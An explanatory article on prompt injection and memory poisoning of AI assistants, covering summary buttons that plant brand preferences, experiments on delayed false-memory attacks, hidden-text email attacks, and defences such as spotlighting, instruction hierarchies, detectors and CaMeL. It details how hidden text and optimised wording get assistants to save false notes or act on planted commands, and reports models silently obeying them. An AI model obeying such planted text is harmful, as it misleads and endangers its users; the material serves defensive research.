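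Many websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies use these buttons to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

1. **Click.** The button is a link to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and the link contains a ready-made prompt.
2. **Prompt.** The assistant opens with the prompt filled in. It asks for a summary of the page and adds a request to remember the company as a trusted source.
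3. **Memory.** The assistant summarises the page, as the reader wanted. It may also save the second request among its notes on the reader's preferences.
4. **Later answers.** Weeks later, the reader asks for a recommendation. The assistant's program adds the saved note to the prompt, and the model may favour the company.

Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

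These figures count attempts, and only those using links that appeared in emails, so they don't show how many websites have such buttons. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any later answer changed. In a demonstration, a fictional website appears in an assistant's saved memories, but the post's account of a finance chief who chooses the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier problems in Copilot.

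The button avoids a common protection, the separation of the user's instructions from outside content, because it puts the company's request where users type their own. Microsoft lists this separation among Copilot's safeguards. Developers could instead have the assistant ask users to confirm before it saves anything from a link. Microsoft advises people to check where such buttons lead and to look through their saved memories. It also tells companies to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but this search would miss a prompt that made the same request in other words.

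### Experiments on delayed memory poisoning

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) experiments with the later steps, which Microsoft did not measure. The attack starts from a document instead of a button. Someone hides text in an article or a code file. When the user asks an assistant about the file, the assistant saves a false note about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand. The note has no effect until a later conversation.

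The researchers describe the process with two formulas:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

*M* is the assistant's stored memory, and *U* is the user's request together with the document. *W* selects what to save, so *M*′ is the old memory plus the new notes. When the user makes a new request *U*′ in another conversation, *R* retrieves the notes that seem relevant and *G* writes the answer *y*. The attacker can influence only the document in *U*, so the attack succeeds only if *W* saves the false note, *R* retrieves it and *G* acts on it.

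The search for wording that works on many documents used two language models in repeated rounds, one to write versions of the hidden text and the other to analyse why each had failed. A separate step reworded the false note to resemble questions the user might later ask, so that a similarity-based memory search would be more likely to retrieve it.

The main test paired documents with 700 false notes. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences, beliefs or personality, and 200 were meant to change what an assistant does with tools, such as where it uploads files. For the later conversations, the researchers mixed 400 of the notes with harmless ones and removed the original document. The table shows, as percentages, how often each model saved the false note when it controlled its own memory, and how often a retrieved note affected its behaviour when the new request was on a related topic.

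| Model | Saved, preferences | Saved, tool use | Affected answers, preferences | Affected actions, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 97 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 92 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 7 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 67 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95 | 81 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 89 | 85 | 80 |

A model that rarely saved planted notes could still act on many of them once they were in its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 7% of the notes about tool use, but when researchers placed such notes in its memory, it acted on 60% of those it received. A saved note looks like something the user once said, so a model has little basis for rejecting it.

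The topic of the later request made the biggest difference. For notes about preferences, the memory system retrieved the false note in 90–95% of related conversations and 3–8% of unrelated ones. A planted preference for one brand of drink would therefore usually appear when the user was shopping for drinks, and rarely otherwise. Notes promoting a product were also among the easiest to get a model to save, which is relevant to the buttons Microsoft found.

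In related conversations, the complete attack succeeded in 41–74% of cases for preferences and 3–66% for tool use. Multiplying the separate rates for GPT-5.4 and tool use gives about 79%, well above the highest figure reported, so they can't simply be combined.

Storage also depended on the program around the model. When a separate memory manager read the conversation and selected what to save, the rate at which preferences were stored fell to 14% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false notes when the researchers presented documents and memory the way Claude's or Gemini's developers do.

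The researchers chose some attacks that had already succeeded and repeated them by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The results confirm that the problem exists in real products, but because of how the attacks were chosen, they don't give a success rate for new ones.

### Protecting the memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change the model's instructions. The simplest adds an order not to save anything at a document's request. A stronger version uses an optimiser called GEPA, which repeatedly tests the order on attacks and rewrites it. The third, spotlighting, puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to form memories from it. The fourth combines the simple order with tags. Each cell below gives the percentage of false preference notes saved under the original attack, then the percentage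 under an attack adapted to the defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude | Gemini | Kimi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple order | 97 / 93 | 95 / 90 | 21 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 87 / 99 | 89 / 97 |
| Optimised order | 0 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 65 | 0 / 25 |
| Spotlighting | 70 / 84 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 79 / 67 |
| Simple order and tags | 16 / 26 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 68 / 56 |

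No defence worked for every model. The optimised order looked nearly perfect against the original attack, but the adapted attack raised Kimi's rate from 6% to 65%. The adapted attack did worse than the original in some cases, so the search for it didn't always find the best wording. A more persistent attacker might therefore exceed these figures.

With either the simple or the optimised order in place, the models still saved notes when users directly asked them to. This is good for users, but it also suggests that the orders would do little against a summary button, because its request arrives as if the user had typed it.

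Two detection methods looked promising. A small classifier that used a model's internal activity could tell poisoned documents from clean ones after training on as few as 125 documents. Given one of each, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious over 95% of the time. A language model that scanned documents before the assistant read them was good at locating the planted text, but it would also have to scan prompts in links to catch the buttons.

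### Where promotion becomes an attack

Planted text is an attack only if its author wants the system to go wrong, and a company that wants an assistant to recommend its product is unlikely to consider the recommendation an error. SEO Sherpa argues that in May Google changed where its spam rules apply, but not the rules themselves. On this view, writing for AI answers is ordinary search marketing, and the existing limits are enough.

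Google's definition is difficult to apply because it depends on purpose. It covers techniques meant to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems, and any change made to get a brand into an AI answer might count as manipulation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, a trade report on the new wording, warns that many popular tips for getting a brand mentioned might now break the rules. Yet some of those tips could improve a page. Adding genuine statistics and quotations can make it more useful to readers as well as more visible to assistants.

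PPC Land reports that an article on a company's own website ranking the company first was enough to get that claim into AI Overviews, and Ray questioned why Google's checks for agreement between sources didn't filter it out. Such an article may not deceive visitors to the site, who can see who wrote the ranking and discount it, but an assistant may repeat the claim without naming the author. The assistant then causes part of the harm, and it could avoid much of it by stating in the answer that the company ranked itself.

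| Practice | What a visitor to the page can see | What the assistant's user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company ranks itself first on its own site | That the company wrote it | The author's interest |
| Paid ranking on an account posing as a news outlet | An apparently independent article | The payment |
| Planted comment in a forum | An unknown person's opinion | That one comment is the only evidence |
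| Summary button with a second request | A button offering a summary | That the assistant may save a preference |

Researchers and regulators are more concerned about concealed payment. China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and its internet regulator has classed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the governance of GEO, also calls for disclosure rules. Such rules would be hard to enforce because each article in the Chinese network looks ordinary by itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms need to look at how groups of accounts behave, such as the 188 accounts that promoted one bicycle brand.

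Microsoft compares the summary buttons to adware, unwanted programs that install themselves to show advertisements, because the buttons work without the user's informed consent and keep working afterwards. They are the clearest case of the four in the table, even if the company behind a button is trustworthy, because an assistant's memory is supposed to record what its user wants and the user never expressed a preference for that company.

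## Defences against injected instructions

An assistant that summarises email has to read text that strangers wrote. Developers can clean that text before the model reads it, train the model not to follow instructions in it, or restrict what the assistant can do after reading it.

In Forcepoint's August 2026 test, hidden text in an email put a false invoice amount and meeting date into every summary. Gibney recommends several protections that the summariser lacked but did not test them, so most of the evidence about them comes from other experiments.

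### Removing invisible text

The simplest protection is to give the model only the text the recipient can see. A program works out which text will be visible on the screen and deletes the rest. For the August email, this would leave almost the same text as the clean version, which the model summarised correctly.

Developers can't rely on the mail program to remove styling that hides text. Gibney found that Outlook's editor removes most of this styling when someone pastes text into it, but that the styling survives if a program sends the email.

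The cleaning program also has to check every place where instructions can be hidden. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda often found them in HTML comments, text hidden by its styling, zero-width characters and Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A program can delete the first three. Base64 is harder to handle because a person can see it but not read it, and emails also use it for ordinary attachments.

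The best figures on false alarms come from the study of hireEZ résumés. About one in seven of the résumés that its faster detector flagged contained only accidental hidden text. If a summariser deletes such text by mistake, it does little harm, because the recipient could not have read the text anyway. Rejecting the whole email would do more harm, since many newsletters hide a line of preview text. The study's more thorough detector would probably be too slow for a busy inbox.

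### Marking the email as untrusted

If the cleaning program misses some hidden text, the developer can still mark the whole email as material the model must not obey. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In each, the developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells it to ignore commands in the marked text.

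| Method | "Please pay by Friday" after marking |
|---|---|
| Delimiting: a marker at each end | `<<Please pay by Friday>>` |
| Datamarking: a marker between all words | `Please^pay^by^Friday` |
| Encoding: the whole text in code | `UGxlYXNlIHBheSBieSBGcmlkYXk=` |

Each of the 1,000 test documents contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents without protection, it followed the instruction in 50–60% of cases. A plain warning in the prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

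Hines and colleagues don't recommend delimiters, because an attacker who learns which markers the developer uses can include them in the email. The forged ending in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment worked in a similar way.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5's scores on four ordinary language tests, including SQuAD. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model often decoded the text incorrectly. GPT-4 did well on most of the encoded tests, so the researchers recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

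The abstract reports that spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. On GPT-3.5, only encoding achieved this, and the researchers advise against using encoding with that model. The result is less impressive because some of the protection may have come from GPT-3.5 being unable to read the encoded emails properly, and so being unable to follow the instructions in them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that Google tested on emails. A program inserted a special token after every eight characters of the sender's name, the subject and the body. Summaries stayed mostly as good as before. But Google's researchers found that the method worked mainly by breaking up the words of the planted command, which made the command harder for the model to recognise. They expected this to work poorly in some languages. The finding also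 suggests that the model doesn't reliably treat the token as a label meaning "do not obey".

In the log experiment, tagging the fields protected summaries less than it protected labels. Pandey and Bhujang averaged the success rates of their four types of planted text. When GPT-4o mini labelled log entries as harmless or malicious, tagging cut the average from 21% to 8%. For summaries, tagging cut it only from 38% to 31%.

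### Training the model to rank instructions

Marking relies on the model to follow the developer's warning, so developers also train models to give some instructions priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an unprotected LLM to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training the model to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from a document.

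According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version of the instruction hierarchy had three levels of trust. Its developers wrote artificial conflicts between the levels and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first with example answers and then with rewards based on human judgements. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises serious violations more. For example, letting a document override a safety rule is penalised more than a smaller violation lower in the hierarchy.

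The paper builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. With the August email, the preferred answer would summarise the visible message, and the rejected answer would contain the hidden figures. The standard loss for one pair is

*L* = −log σ(β × [log(*P*(good) / *P*₀(good)) − log(*P*(bad) / *P*₀(bad))])

*P* is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and *P*₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in *P*. At the start of training, *P* equals *P*₀ and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one.

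SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to a prompt whose document contains a planted command. The model learns to prefer the answer that responds to the user's request over the one that obeys the command. An earlier method, StruQ, puts the request and the document in separate fields with reserved markers between them. It then trains the model on documents that contain planted commands, paired with answers that respond only to the request.

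All such training depends on the surrounding program labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to anything with a privileged label, including an attacker's text if the program mislabels it. Ordinary training data has a similar effect, because in most recorded conversations the model obeys the developer's instructions.

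The standing instructions of Forcepoint's summariser described the email as something "the user provides". If the program also sent the email to the model as the user's own message, the model would have treated the hidden commands as the user's. Training the model not to follow instructions in documents would then have helped very little. The fix takes little work, since the developer only has to pass the email to the model as a document, but a later change to the program can easily undo it.

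### Detecting instructions

Another option is to screen the email with a separate program. Many of these detectors are small language models trained on harmless texts and known injections. If the detector flags an email, the assistant refuses to summarise it or shows a warning. The developer doesn't have to change the main model.

The August email gave the summariser direct commands, which a detector could look for. But detectors miss many attacks that differ from the examples used to build them. The two detectors tested on the hireEZ résumés missed nearly all the manipulated files, mostly because those files contained hidden keywords rather than commands.

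Because real attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day and 10 contain injected instructions. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would find 9 attacks and flag about 100 harmless messages. More than nine in ten warnings would be false, and staff may start to ignore them.

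A simpler program can delete suspicious phrases instead. When Pandey and Bhujang added such a filter to the tagged fields in the log experiment, the average success rate of attacks on summaries fell from 31% to 19%, but the rate for attacks on labelling rose from 8% to 11%. That increase is small enough to be chance, but the filter didn't help with labelling.

Two other detectors test whether the email changes the model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a model the email along with an order to ignore it and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel treats the email as an attack. MELON is for assistants that can use tools, such as one for sending email. It runs the assistant once with the user's real request and again with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it, not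 the user's request. A plain summariser takes no actions, so MELON has nothing to compare.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these methods did well in their designers' tests, which usually used a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. Ten were meant at least partly to stop prompt injection, and the other two dealt with jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules.

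The researchers used automatic methods that repeatedly propose an attack, measure how well it works and improve it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows how often the automatic attacks succeeded against the injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Over 95% |
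| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using assistants, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The attacks also got past Data Sentinel in every case, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

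These figures show that a determined attacker can get past each defence, but not how often ordinary attackers would. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Those attacking detectors also received the confidence score after each attempt. The tests differed between defences, so the table doesn't show that PIGuard is the best one. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of attempts, which is needed to turn these counts into success rates.

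Several of these detectors are public, so an attacker can test versions of an email on a copy and send only the one that worked. The attacker may therefore not need to see the recipient's detector scores, which are hidden from most senders.

Adding more detectors helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only one in 1,000 if their misses were independent. But an attacker who can test an email against all three will keep only the versions that they all miss. Nasr and colleagues got past every combination of detectors they tried. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may be many of the attacks an ordinary inbox receives.

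Some of the researchers making this criticism work for the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that a test can never prove a defence secure, only fail to break it. They want designers of new defences to try hard to break their own work and to make it easy for others to try.

### Checking the summary

A developer can also check the finished summary, for example with a program that extracts every name, date and amount and looks for each one in the visible part of the email. The August summaries would fail this check because the amount of 46,200 euros appeared only in the hidden text. The check doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's command, so rewording the command wouldn't help the attacker.

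Gibney recommends comparing the output with the source, and Barracuda recommends validating the output, but neither reports how well this works. The number of false alarms would depend on how strictly the program matches. A summary may correctly turn "next Thursday" into a date or add up two charges, and a search for exact matches would flag both. A language model could allow for such differences, but it would have to read the email, so the attacker could try to mislead it as well.

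The program would also have to look for omissions, such as the deadline missing from the August summaries. Every good summary leaves something out, so the developer has to decide in advance which details a summary must include, such as deadlines and amounts owed. This is easier for invoices than for correspondence in general.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model summarising logs should name the fields that support any conclusion that an event was harmless. An analyst could then see when the conclusion came from text a visitor typed.

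### Removing links

In the Copilot attacks, a planted instruction could make the assistant put private messages into a web address. A developer can prevent this leak by deleting all links and images from the summary, so that the browser has no address to open even if the model writes one.

This is somewhat less convenient for users, because they have to open the email to join a meeting or track a parcel. A less drastic rule would keep only links whose complete address already appears in the visible email. It would remove any link that the model had altered to include private information, because the altered address would not appear in the email. But it would keep a phishing link that the attacker had put in the visible text.

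Removing links does not stop other kinds of false content. The Gemini demonstration used a telephone number, and the August email needed only an amount and a date. Even without a link, a planted security alert could frighten someone into calling a number or replying to the email.

### Asking a person to approve

Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to a supplier's details. If an injected instruction tells an assistant to pay an invoice, the assistant then has to ask a person first. Each request interrupts someone, and people who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

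An assistant must ask the user before it acts. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described a test of Manus, an assistant that can run programs and read a user's Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email containing a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user. The researchers concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction and stopped only when a security check detected the danger. They then disguised a harmless piece of code so that the check didn't detect it in time. Manus ran the code and warned the user afterwards. The company behind Manus has fixed this particular flaw.

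The protection approval provides also depends on the information the person receives. If someone asks for a summary of an invoice and approves the payment based on it, approval adds no protection against a false amount. Showing the original email or the details of the last payment to the same supplier on the approval screen would help.

### Keeping the email away from decisions

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) assumes that some injected instructions will always get past a model's defences. It limits the damage by preventing the model that reads untrusted text from controlling the assistant's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, describes how it works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Anna the amount of the supplier's latest invoice.

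1. **Plan.** One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the supplier's latest email, extract the invoice amount, and send it to Anna.
2. **Read.** A second model reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. **Label.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It stores the amount with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
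4. **Check.** Before sending, the interpreter passes the action, the amount and its labels to a policy, which allows or refuses the action.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, the second model may try to follow it, but the inbox won't be forwarded because the plan contains no step for that and the second model can't add one.

The fourth step is needed because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address given in the supplier's email. The plan would be what the user wanted, but the attacker could change the address. A policy can block the sending of a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted email, or require the user's confirmation.

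The labels also make CaMeL more precise than a sandbox, which restricts a program to certain operations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction could still make the program send private data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from. The paper adds that the design suits companies that can't retrain the models they use.

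Someone has to write the policies, though, and strict ones will block legitimate requests. A user who asks the assistant to "do whatever Anna's email says" is deliberately letting the email determine the actions, so a system that plans without reading it can't carry out the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

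For summaries, CaMeL's main limitation is in the second step. A summary's content has to come from the email, so the second model must write the summary or supply its facts. If the August email misled that model, it would return 46,200 euros, and the interpreter would correctly record the email as the source. Showing this amount to the user doesn't break any rule, because the user asked for it. CaMeL can stop the assistant from paying a false invoice without permission, but it can't detect that the invoice is false.

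### A forged message with no instructions

Forcepoint's September emails are a harder test of all these defences. 三村 reports that in one version, the forged second message was visible and contained no commands, yet all ten summaries included the false amount and date. Forcepoint tested only an unprotected summariser, so the result in the table below is predicted from the email's contents, not measured.

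| Defence | Likely effect on the forged message |
|---|---|
| Removing invisible text | None, because the recipient can see the message |
| Marking and ranking | Little, because the model can treat the text as data and still summarise it |
| Detecting instructions | None, because there are no instructions |
| Checking amounts and dates | None, because the false ones are in the email |
| Removing links | None, because the attack doesn't need a link |
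| Human approval | Helps only if the person checks the amount elsewhere |
| CaMeL | Stops unauthorised actions, but the summary is still false |

Two of Gibney's recommendations could help indirectly. One is to separate the email's real headers from its body. A program with access to the real sender and date could add a note for the model that the email contains only one genuine message and that any other sender or date in the body is just text.

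A mail program could also check whether it received the second message separately and, if it didn't, note that in the summary. This check would sometimes cast doubt on honest emails, because people often forward conversations that the new recipient was never part of. It would also fail if the attacker wrote a false amount in an ordinary email.

The other recommendation is to treat the output as untrusted. For the forged thread, the most useful summary would include both amounts and who appears to have given each one. The reader still wouldn't know which amount is right, but would know to ask. The voting methods described earlier for planted documents could settle the question only if the assistant had other sources, such as the purchase order.

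### Where things stood in 2026

In 2026 tests of assistants that can take actions, current models were still vulnerable to carefully prepared emails. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes MemGhost, a program that writes emails to plant false notes in an assistant's memory. Its designers trained it against their own copy of an assistant, so it needed no contact with the victim before sending the email.

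An attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved the note, didn't mention it to the user, and later gave a different answer because of it. In one case, the note falsely stated that the user's daily limit for bank transfers had risen to $10,000. In 56 new cases with the assistant working in the background, the full attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

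Cruder attempts mostly failed, so training and warnings evidently stop some attacks. Attacks also generally succeeded less often when the user could see the assistant's reply. The tests began with the attacker's email already in an inbox the assistant read, so they don't show how many such emails would get past a spam filter.

These figures don't apply to plain summaries. A summariser without memory or tools can't save a note or send money, so an attacker can only change what it writes. Results for such attacks vary more. Most of the frontier models that Wanjura and colleagues tested resisted hidden requests for a high grade, while the Forcepoint emails misled a small, unprotected model every time.

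The difference between grading papers and summarising emails may come more from the attacks than from the models. A hidden request for praise conflicts with the user's instructions, and developers train their models to reject such instructions. A false correction to an invoice can look like ordinary content, and a model that ignored all corrections would summarise emails poorly.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. In August 2023, it wrote that the weakness might be inherent in LLM technology. In December 2025, it was no more hopeful, and advised developers to concentrate on making attacks less likely and less harmful. For an assistant that can act, this means restricting its access and permissions. For a summariser, the equivalent is to make the summary easy to check against the original, for example by linking each amount to the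 sentence it came from.
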